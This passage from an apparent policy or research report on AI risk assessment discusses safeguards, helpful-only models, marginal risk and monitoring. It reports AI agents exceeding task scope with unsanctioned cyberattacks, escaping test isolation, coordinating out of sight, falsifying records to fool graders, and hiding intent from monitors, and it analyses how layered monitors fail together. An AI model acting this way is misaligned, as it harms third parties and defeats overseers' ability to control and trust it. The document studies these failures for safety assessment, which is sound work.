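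A developer can read this condition in two ways. The first is as a scenario to assess, where the developer asks what the model might do if nobody supervised it. This would produce the rating $R(m, d, S \setminus L)$, where $L$ contains every form of human oversight. The second is as a condition on the real deployment, so that an attack under good supervision falls outside the definition. The second reading seems closer to the text, which concerns what the developer's own activities will contribute to. But a developer can't remove the risk just by naming a supervisor, because it is foreseeable that supervisors will sometimes be absent, monitors will crash and people will approve things without reading them.

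Evading control raises the same difficulty as Google's level for stealth, since a model can only evade controls that exist. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. Developers must also report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. An incident like the one in which OpenAI's agent turned off security alerts because it misread an instruction probably wouldn't have to be reported under this rule, since the agent wasn't deceiving anyone.

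New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began with slightly different wording from California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 included, as one route to "critical harm", a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. A person who only watches an agent doesn't intervene, so monitoring alone wouldn't have taken an attack outside that definition. Under California's law, a developer could argue that watching counts as oversight or supervision. New York's 2025 version also didn't make evading control a separate route to critical harm, though a failure of controls could be a reportable safety incident. Later amendments brought New York's law closer to California's.

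### What the voluntary standards leave open

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that use it should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. They choose for themselves how much risk to tolerate and which safeguards to leave out when they first estimate risk.

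NIST also describes residual risk in two ways, as the risk that remains after treatment and as the sum of all "unmitigated risks". Under the second description, a company might leave out a risk that its monitor reduces but doesn't eliminate. Two companies could therefore follow the framework carefully and still report figures that aren't comparable.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. Both define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so what counts as a risk depends on the organisation's objectives. Harm to customers' privacy would count only if the coding agent's company made that privacy one of its objectives, or at least recognised that it affects them. The standard lists the level of automation as a possible source of risk, which should prompt an assessor to ask who can step in. It lets the organisation decide how much risk is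 acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) goes further because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company must have a repeatable process for assessing and treating AI risks, assess how its systems could affect people and society, and have a manager approve the residual risks. It still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An auditor can confirm that a manager accepted the coding agent's residual risk, but customers can't tell from the certificate whether the company assumed someone would answer an alert on a Sunday when it estimated that risk.

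## What to leave out, and what to compare with, when rating an AI model

A company rating an AI model has to choose which safeguards to leave out and what to compare the model with. One company may ask how much more harm people could do with the model than with a search engine, and another how much more they could do than with last month's models. A reader who doesn't know about these choices could misjudge both ratings.

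Assessors can answer the FAIR school's objection by naming the safeguards they leave out. They can easily name the coding agent's isolation, monitor and review, but safeguards that a developer trained into the model are harder to name.

### Whether alignment training counts as a safeguard

Alignment training makes a model behave as its developer intends, for example by refusing some requests and staying within the limits of a task. Google lists safety fine-tuning, a form of alignment training, among its deployment mitigations, alongside monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI named alignment as one of three safeguards, with monitoring and security measures. Two weeks later, in explaining its plans for Astra, OpenAI distinguished alignment from its safeguards, calling for a very high standard of alignment and describing the safeguards as "a second layer of defense".

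OpenAI may have meant nothing by the change of wording. But if an assessor wants to leave out every safeguard, the August description would require removing the alignment training, while the September one would allow keeping it as a fact about the model.

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it to follow instructions and use tools. The later training makes the model more useful and easier to direct, so an assessor can't neatly remove only the part that makes it safe. Removing all of the later training would leave a raw text predictor, which nobody deploys. That model would probably be worse than the finished one at breaking into servers, because it wouldn't reliably stick to the task. Removing the most safeguards could therefore produce the lowest hazard rating.

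Srivastava avoids this problem by leaving trained refusals in the baseline, but those refusals then lower the rating even if a user could bypass them with a few minutes of prompting.

### Three versions of one model

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least roughly as capable as the released model on harmless subjects. They acknowledge that such a model may never have existed during training, because developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version for the tests.

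In the notation for the coding agent, switching off a filter takes something out of $S$, while making a helpful-only version replaces $m$ with a different model, $m'$:

$$R(m, d, S \setminus L) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(m', d, S \setminus L)$$

The second expression is the risk of a close relative of the released model. Assessors can choose between three versions for their tests:

| Version | What the tests measure | What they can miss |
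|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, outer filters off | What someone could do if every refusal failed | How the released model tends to behave |
| Released model, outer filters off | The model's own refusals and tendencies | Skills that the refusals hide, and whatever the filters would stop |
| Full system | What a user can get from the product | What happens when a safeguard fails |

A helpful-only version isn't always more capable than the ordinary model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary model scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein, while a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only one 0.45. These differences are small and may be noise. Still, assessors should treat a helpful-only version as one more attempt to bring out a model's skills,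 not as an upper limit on them.

Which version of the model to test depends on how harm would come about. An assessor worried about misuse needs the helpful-only model, because determined users will try to get around refusals. But that model doesn't reliably show what the released model might do on its own initiative, because the developer trained the released model to have different tendencies. To assess that risk, the assessor should test the released model with the outer filters off, so that the results include the effect of its alignment training.

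### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report tests from before and after they add safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. They discuss four combinations:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | Perhaps safe for now, but the developer should fix the refusals before it has a more capable model |
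| **Tests find a dangerous capability** | Perhaps safe to offer through the developer's own servers, with restrictions and well-protected weights | Not ready for any release |

In a survey of what developers had published about models from 2024, OpenAI stood out for comparing both versions of its o1 model in detail. Anthropic gave results for a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused, and didn't report how well its safeguards worked. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no rates. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models in them still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested released versions, perhaps because those were the only versions developers gave them.

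Bowen and colleagues also made this comparison. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer, and refusal with 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. If the safety limit for the knowledge score is 60%, o1 might be acceptable behind restrictions, while GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. If the limit is 80%, both are acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are mainly a warning about later models.

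The decision therefore depends as much on the choice of limit as on the measurements. The results are also rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only about four to six, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration.

One objection to reporting both results is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help with chemical weapons, it hardly matters whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also need to plan for more capable models and for safeguards that fail. This reply is persuasive for a model with dangerous skills, because strong refusals don't show how much harm would follow if someone got past them. For a harmless model, the refusal tests are mostly practice for testing more capable ones.

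A more practical objection is that keeping a helpful-only model is dangerous, because anyone who steals it gets a model that refuses nothing. Bowen and colleagues think strict access rules can deal with this. But testing with fewer safeguards has already gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber evaluation with developers' classifiers off and internet access on, to measure what the models could do. In July 2026 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system, and AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

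### How OpenAI adjusts Astra's scores

OpenAI now publishes more than one score for the same biology test. One test of practical laboratory knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions, and experts' most common answers are right 80% of the time. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal and every partial answer given for safety reasons as correct.

If each question counts once, Astra answered 38 correctly, and the adjustment added another 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, handles refusals differently in its own tests by excluding the refused questions. Applied here, that method would give

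$$\frac{38}{60 - 16} \approx 86\%$$

OpenAI's adjustment gives a deliberately cautious upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of the 16 wrong. SecureBio's method assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the others. Both adjusted scores put Astra above the experts, while its raw score puts it below them. A newer model can also get a lower raw score than its predecessor just because it refuses more questions.

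On three similar tests, the adjustment didn't move Astra across the threshold. On virology troubleshooting, for example, it scored 55.78% before adjustment and 63.11% after, both far above the 31% threshold. So the choice of method may determine the outcome on one test even if it makes no difference on most.

OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of the model and two versions with safeguards, and ran the capability tests with its production classifiers off. That is better access than most outside evaluators in the earlier survey had. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests covered the model without its production safeguards, so they measure only one layer of protection.

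### An attack rate of 29.2%

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulated security tests of Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model went outside the test's scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

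For these tests, AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour, and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The results show what Astra sometimes does when its own training is the main thing restraining it. The attack rate of nearly a third is therefore not an estimate of how often the full system would let an attack through during ordinary security work.

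The percentages count only completed attacks, so Astra's higher figure than Sol's may come partly from greater skill rather than a stronger tendency to attack. The number of attempts would help separate the two.

The human oversight assumed in the baseline also affects the rating. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a person had answered and refused, Astra might have stopped in cases where Sol would have gone ahead. AISI's ranking of Astra and Sol therefore applies to a deployment without real supervision, and could change under an attentive supervisor.

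OpenAI's own simulation gave the opposite order, with only Sol going after the tempting security systems. Both results can be right because the tasks and temptations differed, but they make it hard to treat good alignment as a fixed property that an assessor can measure once and assume everywhere. AISI also found that Astra occasionally completed an attack even after clearer instructions limited it to the listed local systems.

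In a cyber test, the target's defences are a second set of safeguards, in addition to the model's own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The models' safeguards were off. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, a Windows feature that protects login details was off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A 100% success rate against that network is weak evidence of how the models would do against a company whose staff would notice an intruder in the first hour. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

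### When anyone can download the model

A developer that releases a model's weights can count far fewer safeguards when rating its risk. People who run their own copy don't have to install the developer's classifiers, and the developer can't see their requests or close their accounts. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can train them away. When Bowen and colleagues did this with open models from Meta's Llama 3 family, refusals fell sharply, but the models did about as well as before on the chemistry questions.

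An assessor should therefore rate such a release using the helpful-only version, $m'$, and leave out everything the developer would otherwise run on its own servers. The deployment $d$ also becomes much broader, because it has to cover whatever downloaders are likely to build. Since nobody can recall the copies, the rating has to allow for tampering methods that people haven't invented yet.

A developer can still credit safeguards that survive tampering. One candidate is removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open models of proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A developer could reasonably credit such filtering against a casual user, but before crediting it against a well-funded laboratory, the developer should pay a capable team to try to restore the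 missing knowledge.

Protections in the outside world, such as vaccines and patched software, also remain after a release. An assessor can count those that already exist, though a model that finds new software flaws quickly may leave less time to patch them.

A model's safeguards can be removed even when its developer keeps the weights private. Someone could steal the weights, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. Bowen and colleagues report that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, which made it trivial to remove the safeguards. An assessor should ask what each group of users can change rather than rely on the label "closed".

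Google's framework allows it to release the weights of a model that has reached a capability level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. This test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than Google would accept from a less useful one.

### What to compare the model with

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other models already make possible. It depends on which tools and models the assessor counts as existing, and there are several ways to choose them.

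The most demanding comparison is with a world without generative AI. Researchers can approximate it in a trial by giving one group of volunteers a model and another group only books and ordinary websites. This shows AI's total effect, but the second group's conditions become less realistic every year as AI spreads into search engines and office software.

An assessor can also compare the model with what people could do at a fixed date. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons in its Preparedness Framework, judging how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays the same as models improve, but the world changes, so an assessor has to decide whether to count defences built since 2021.

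Finally, an assessor can compare the model with others that people can use today. Google does this when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if other developers protect similar models to the same level. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

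### Ten increases of 5%

Some invented figures show how much the comparison matters. Suppose a country would have 80 serious cyberattacks a year without generative AI, and has 100 with the models available on some fixed date. Developers then release ten models one after another, and each adds 5% to the risk left by the last. After $n$ models, the number of attacks is

$$R_n = 100 \times 1.05^n$$

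Suppose also that every developer treats an increase of 10% or more as material.

| Models released | Attacks per year | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the fixed date | Increase over a world without generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% | 60% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% | 104% |

Developers who compare each model with the previous one never find a material increase, even though attacks have risen by 63%. Each developer truthfully reports that its model added only 5%. If they measured the increase from the fixed date instead, the second model would already have crossed the limit.

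The example holds defences constant. If defenders became 5% better with every release, the number of attacks would stay roughly the same, and a fixed comparison based only on the models' skill would raise a false alarm.

### For and against marginal risk

The case for comparing a model with its current rivals is that a developer controls only its own release. If attackers would use another model instead, withholding this one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. A new model with good safeguards might also reduce harm by drawing people away from a less safe one. This argument is sound for a single decision, provided attackers would switch.

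Equal test scores don't show that an open model would help the same people as a closed one. A well-known product that works reliably, costs little and gives patient explanations may help people who would never manage to set up a downloaded model. Open models also catch up quickly. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. A closed model that adds a good deal of risk in January could therefore add very little by August without changing. Its developer could then cite the low marginal risk as a reason to relax its safeguards.

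The argument has a more basic weakness when several developers use it at once. Suppose companies A and B have equally dangerous models with poor safeguards, and attackers can use either. Writing $R(A, B)$ for the risk with both models available,

$$R(A, B) - R(B) \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(A, B) - R(A) \approx 0$$

Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, but the risk would fall a lot if both withdrew. Google recognises a version of this problem when it writes that its mitigations protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

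Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to what one developer should do next, but a bad measure of whether the overall situation is acceptable. Developers could also publish the increase in risk since a fixed date. Google already does something similar with updates to its own models by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full capability assessment, so small gains between assessments are counted together. The same rule would work for marginal risk if a developer compared each release with the models available at its last full assessment.

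### What evidence would settle the disputes

The useful evidence about trained refusals is how much effort it takes to overcome them. A developer could give skilled testers a fixed budget and report how well they overcame the refusals with prompts, with a fine-tuning service, and with access to the weights. If a week's work is enough, the assessor should leave the refusals out of any rating that covers people willing to spend a week on it.

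To assess actions that nobody asked for, developers could run the same tasks several times, changing one thing each time, such as the classifiers, the instructions or whether a person answers requests for permission. That would show how much each one affects Astra's behaviour. It would not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so developers would also need records from real use.

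A trial with three groups could measure both marginal risk and the total effect of AI. The first group would work without generative AI, the second with the best model already available, and the third with the new model. The difference between the second and third groups would be the new model's marginal contribution, and the difference between the first and third would be the total effect. Developers could also find out whether people they ban for misuse succeed with another model, which would test the claim that attackers just switch models.

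No trial can determine how much added risk is too much. A regulator could set a limit on the total risk that all developers add after a fixed date, so that the tenth company to add 5% would have to include what the other nine had already added.

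## Whether safeguards can be counted when the system can act on them

An assessor who leaves safeguards out of a rating has to add them back to estimate the residual risk. In layer of protection analysis, engineers do this by multiplying the layers' failure rates. This method is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the danger they guard against. Both kinds of independence are doubtful for an AI agent, because it can run into a safeguard while working on a task and look for a way around it.

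### Two layers with a shared weakness

Take two layers that each fail 1 time in 100. If they are independent, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. But they may run on the same power supply, or the same technician may have set both up wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear engineering in the 1970s. The model treats a fraction $\beta$ of each layer's failures as shared and the rest as independent. If each layer fails with probability $p$, then approximately

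$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives

$$0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.001081$$

or about 1 time in 925. That is nearly eleven times the independent figure, although nine-tenths of each layer's failures still have nothing to do with the other layer. A third layer with the same weakness hardly helps. It brings the figure to about 1 in 1,000, when multiplying would give 1 in a million.

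The coding agent's monitor and its human reviewer could both fail for the same reason, because both read text that the agent wrote. A plausible but false comment in a script could mislead the monitor and later the reviewer.

Srivastava wants assessors to disclose shared causes of failure and bound the effect of dependence. If the company knows only that each of two layers fails 1 time in 100, both could fail together anywhere from never to 1 time in 100. An assessor who assumes the worst case gives the second layer no credit. That seems too harsh for two safeguards that work in obviously different ways, but it rightly requires the company to show that the second layer adds protection.

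### A miss rate that depends on the model

Sticky contents in a tank can clog its relief valve, and engineers allow for that. But the clogging isn't deliberate, and being more dangerous doesn't make the contents better at finding the valve's weak points. So engineers can test the valve and expect the result to hold for similar contents.

A monitor that catches a clumsy model may miss a skilled one. Let $h(c)$ be the chance in a year that an agent of capability $c$ would wreck a server if nothing stopped it, and $p(c)$ the chance that the monitor misses the attempt:

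$$R(c) = h(c)\,p(c)$$

In the invented coding agent example, the chance of an attempt that would succeed if the monitor missed it was 10%, and the monitor missed one attempt in five, so the risk was 2%. Suppose the company switches to a stronger model. That chance doubles to 20%, and the monitor now misses half of the attempts. The risk is now 10%, but an assessor who reused the old miss rate would report 4%.

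Rating the hazard and the safeguards separately amounts to assuming that risk splits into two factors:

$$R(m, d, S) = f(m, d)\,g(S)$$

If the monitor's miss rate depends on the model, the second factor becomes $g(S, m)$, and nobody can work it out by studying the monitor alone. A company that sells monitors couldn't accurately quote one miss rate for all its customers. Similarly, nobody can work out a model's rating on Google's stealth level by studying the model alone, because the rating depends on the oversight the model faces.

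The share of failures with a common cause can also rise with capability. A model good enough to mislead the monitor may also be good at writing explanations that satisfy the engineer. Suppose a stronger model gets past each of the two layers in the first example 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 100, and half of those failures now share a cause. Both layers then fail together about 1 time in 19 instead of 1 in 925, an almost fiftyfold increase, although each layer alone fails only ten times as often.

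All this matters much less if the model stays within its limits. If a skilled agent never works around a safeguard, the safeguard fails about as often as ordinary accidents would cause it to.

### What OpenAI's July 2026 test took for granted

In its first account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The company had switched off its production classifiers and used models with reduced refusals to measure the most they could do, so isolation was the main remaining safeguard.

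Two later reviews show what else the test relied on. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research.

| Assumption | What the reviews found |
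|---|---|
| Agents with no direct internet connection can't get online | Agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software |
| Agents in separate environments work alone | About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| The agents can solve the tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those |
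| Staff will stop a run that goes wrong | On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary |

Monitoring could have covered some of these gaps, but Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in the tests where the incident began.

The agents used the same internal service to get online and to leave each other messages. An assessor who had listed "no internet access" and "no contact between agents" as two separate safeguards, and multiplied their failure rates, would have badly underestimated the chance of both failing. The agents' attempts weren't independent either, because once one agent found a way past an obstacle, it could tell hundreds of others.

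The safeguards also affected the hazard. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Some of that training took place before an earlier gap in the isolation was closed. A weak safeguard in the spring therefore probably made the model more likely to test safeguards in July. An assessor who rated the hazard first and the safeguards afterwards would have had nowhere to record this effect.

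OpenAI had several chances to notice. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken over the internal service. They took it offline, fixed what they had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back online the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet grasped how much the agents were communicating.

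The reviews seem to disagree about whether the agents falsified their own records. The agents were trying to make cheating look legitimate to an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings could be true if they refer to different records. This matters because a monitor that reads a record the agent can edit isn't independent of the agent.

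Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report or its plans to prevent a repeat.

### Other failures in testing

NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that, in the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Anthropic had misconfigured those evaluations. Companies need to count such human mistakes in their risk assessments, even for a model that wouldn't work around a safeguard. Misconfiguration is also a typical common cause of failure, since engineers tend to reuse the same settings in many tests.

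OpenAI added six reports of its own in September. In one, an unreleased research model had written instructions in its notes to disregard its normal constraints. The safeguard was the model's trained restraint, and the notes worked against it.

METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the July incident wasn't a one-off, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs went well or how many failures went unnoticed.

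### Models that are harder to monitor

Many of the agents in the July incident wrote openly in their reasoning about their plans to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in disguising this reasoning, even while working on ways to falsify their actions. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence of these plans.

Later models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra's monitorability had fallen, and the Greek outlet InfoCom reports that OpenAI also found that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable. Developers can also make monitoring harder by accident. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised a model for reasoning about misbehaviour, it mostly kept misbehaving but hid its intent.

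Risk can fall even when monitorability falls. If one model misbehaves in 1% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of those, 0.1% of runs go wrong unnoticed. If a second model misbehaves in only 0.1% of runs but the monitor catches half of those, 0.05% go wrong unnoticed. OpenAI seems to have something like this in mind, since its research list, *Safety Systems*, includes a paper that adds "post-control risk" to its usual measure of monitorability.

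The company estimates how often a model misbehaves partly from what the monitor flags, so a model that becomes harder to monitor can look better behaved than it is. For the second model, the monitor flags 0.05% of runs. An assessor who still believed that the monitor caught 90% of misbehavior would put the true rate at about 0.056%, a little over half the actual rate, and would think that almost no misbehavior went undetected.

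### The case for counting tested layers

Safeguards can still reduce risk when they share weaknesses. In the bad case above, where each layer failed 1 time in 10 and half of those failures had a common cause, the second layer cut failures by nearly half. An assessor who ignored the second layer would overestimate the risk and might advise the company against adding it.

Tests of real systems also provide evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. OpenAI also reports an earlier exercise in which it replayed a small set of situations where a model had misbehaved inside the company. It says that new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and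 that staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI then replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation, as Diario TI points out. It also built the monitoring after studying the incident. The recorded agents weren't reacting to these monitors, so the replay can't show what agents would have done if they had known about them. An alert also doesn't stop agents by itself, and OpenAI let the run continue after an alert in June.

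The September breach is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. Isolation failed again, but this time the failure didn't last for days. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

OpenAI now has up to four stages of monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how lightweight detectors pass suspicious activity to an AI reviewer, which passes it to an investigating agent. This sounds like a series of protective layers, but each stage mostly sees only what the one before it passed on. Suppose each of three stages recognises 95% of real problems. The chance that an alert gets through all three is

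$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

so the system misses about 14% of problems. Someone who treated the stages as independent backups would multiply the miss rates instead and arrive at 1 in 8,000. The real system does better than the simple calculation suggests, because it checks a long run many times. It also skips the first stage for the most important training runs and sends all of their activity to the reviewer.

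Critics accept that monitoring helps for now. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for layering its controls but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get round their restrictions and are getting better at it. The September result covers only one model and one kind of escape, so it doesn't refute this view, but it does justify counting the monitoring as a safeguard for models and behaviour similar to those it has worked on.

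### Safety cases for training

A safety case is one place to argue for such credit. Feakins and colleagues trace the idea to safety-critical industries, and OpenAI's September guidelines apply it to reinforcement learning, though not to deployment inside or outside the company. The guidelines have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **Alignment:** developers should review training tasks, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block a run.
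- **Containment:** developers should attack their own test environments with versions of the model in training, and also check every service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring:** a live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, contact an on-call person and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

Several of the details would make the safeguards less dependent on the model and on each other. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would settle the kind of disagreement that the two July reviews left open. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. An automatic pause would have stopped the test on 27 June whatever the on-call staff thought. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle. IT之家 notes that Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the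 models, so each research task doesn't need its own way of shutting down.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. Using similar models helps here, because a copy of a model should find many of the same escape routes as the original, provided it makes a full effort. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Similarity is more of a worry when one model monitors another, because an argument that persuades an agent may also persuade a monitor from the same family.

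### Whether the people in charge understand the safeguards

A person can approve a sound safety case without understanding it, especially if an AI system drafted much of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing whether decision-makers understand what they approve. Decision-makers would state what they do and don't understand about the decision, the system and the safety argument. They would then have to show that they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise that understanding.

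For example, an examiner might ask how the hazards would shift if the company halved its overseers' capacity. The coding agent shows why this is a good question. The engineer misses one bad change in five. If she has time to read only half the changes and the rest go through unread, the share of bad changes that get past her is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$$

Halving the reviewer's capacity has tripled the failures. If the agent can tell which changes she won't read, it could confine the harmful ones to those, and she would catch none. A manager who said the risk would double probably assumed that the reviewer has a fixed failure rate.

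Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They questioned the claim that the company could withdraw a scheming agent in time, because staff need time to respond to a warning, the agent may become more capable while the claim still stands, and some of its code may already be in robots that customers own. The exercise changed the safety argument and the design, which suggests the questions are useful. But nobody has given the tests to a real decision-maker, so it is unknown whether people who pass them make better decisions.

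### Measurements that would settle how much credit is due

For layered safeguards, the most useful figure is how often they all fail together. Testers could have an agent attack the whole set at once and compare the joint failure rate with the product of the separate rates. To rule out a joint failure rate as high as 1 in 925 with 95% confidence, they would need about 2,800 attempts with no joint failures. For 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. Nobody could make that many attempts by hand, but OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. The attempts would have to differ from each other, and the agents should know about the safeguards, since agents in real use may learn about them.

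The developer should repeat the test with increasingly capable models and plot the monitor's miss rate against capability. The assessor can go on rating hazard and safeguards separately if the miss rate stays flat, but if it rises, the assessor shouldn't rely on the monitor's results with one model when assessing the next. OpenAI warns that later models may recognize test environments that earlier ones did not, so the developer would also have to make the tests more realistic each time.

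These results can be checked against records from real use. Where OpenAI uses its first-stage detectors, it sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, to estimate what the detectors miss. The estimate leaves out anything the reviewer would also miss, so people should examine some of the sample, preferably people from outside the company. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. With that access, the investigators could also repeat OpenAI's replay.

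Companies could run unannounced drills to measure how long staff take to stop a run and how often they decide not to. The alert in June 2026 reached on-call staff, who traced it to the right test, so it would have counted as a success if only detection were measured.

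## Defining hazard for systems whose capabilities change

A company can test its coding agent together with all its safeguards, get a good result, and find a few months later that the result no longer applies. An AI model can start doing things it didn't do before without anyone altering it, perhaps because a user has found a better way to phrase the task. Machine inspectors rarely have this problem, because a saw doesn't get sharper by itself. Whoever writes a hazard entry for an AI model has to decide how much of this growth in capability the entry covers.

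### Six ways for capability to grow

| Source of growth | Example with the coding agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | An engineer finds instructions that make the model plan its work more carefully | Nothing, except that people learn what $m$ could already do |
| More computing at use | The company lets the agent work on one problem for a day instead of an hour | $d$ |
| New tools | The agent gets a program that scans networks | $d$ |
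| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model further on security work | $m$ |
| Learning or memory in use | The agent keeps notes on how the servers are set up | $d$, or $m$ if the notes go into further training |
| Many copies | Fifty agents work on one job and share what they find | $d$ |

A company that reopened its assessment only when it changed the model would miss most of these.

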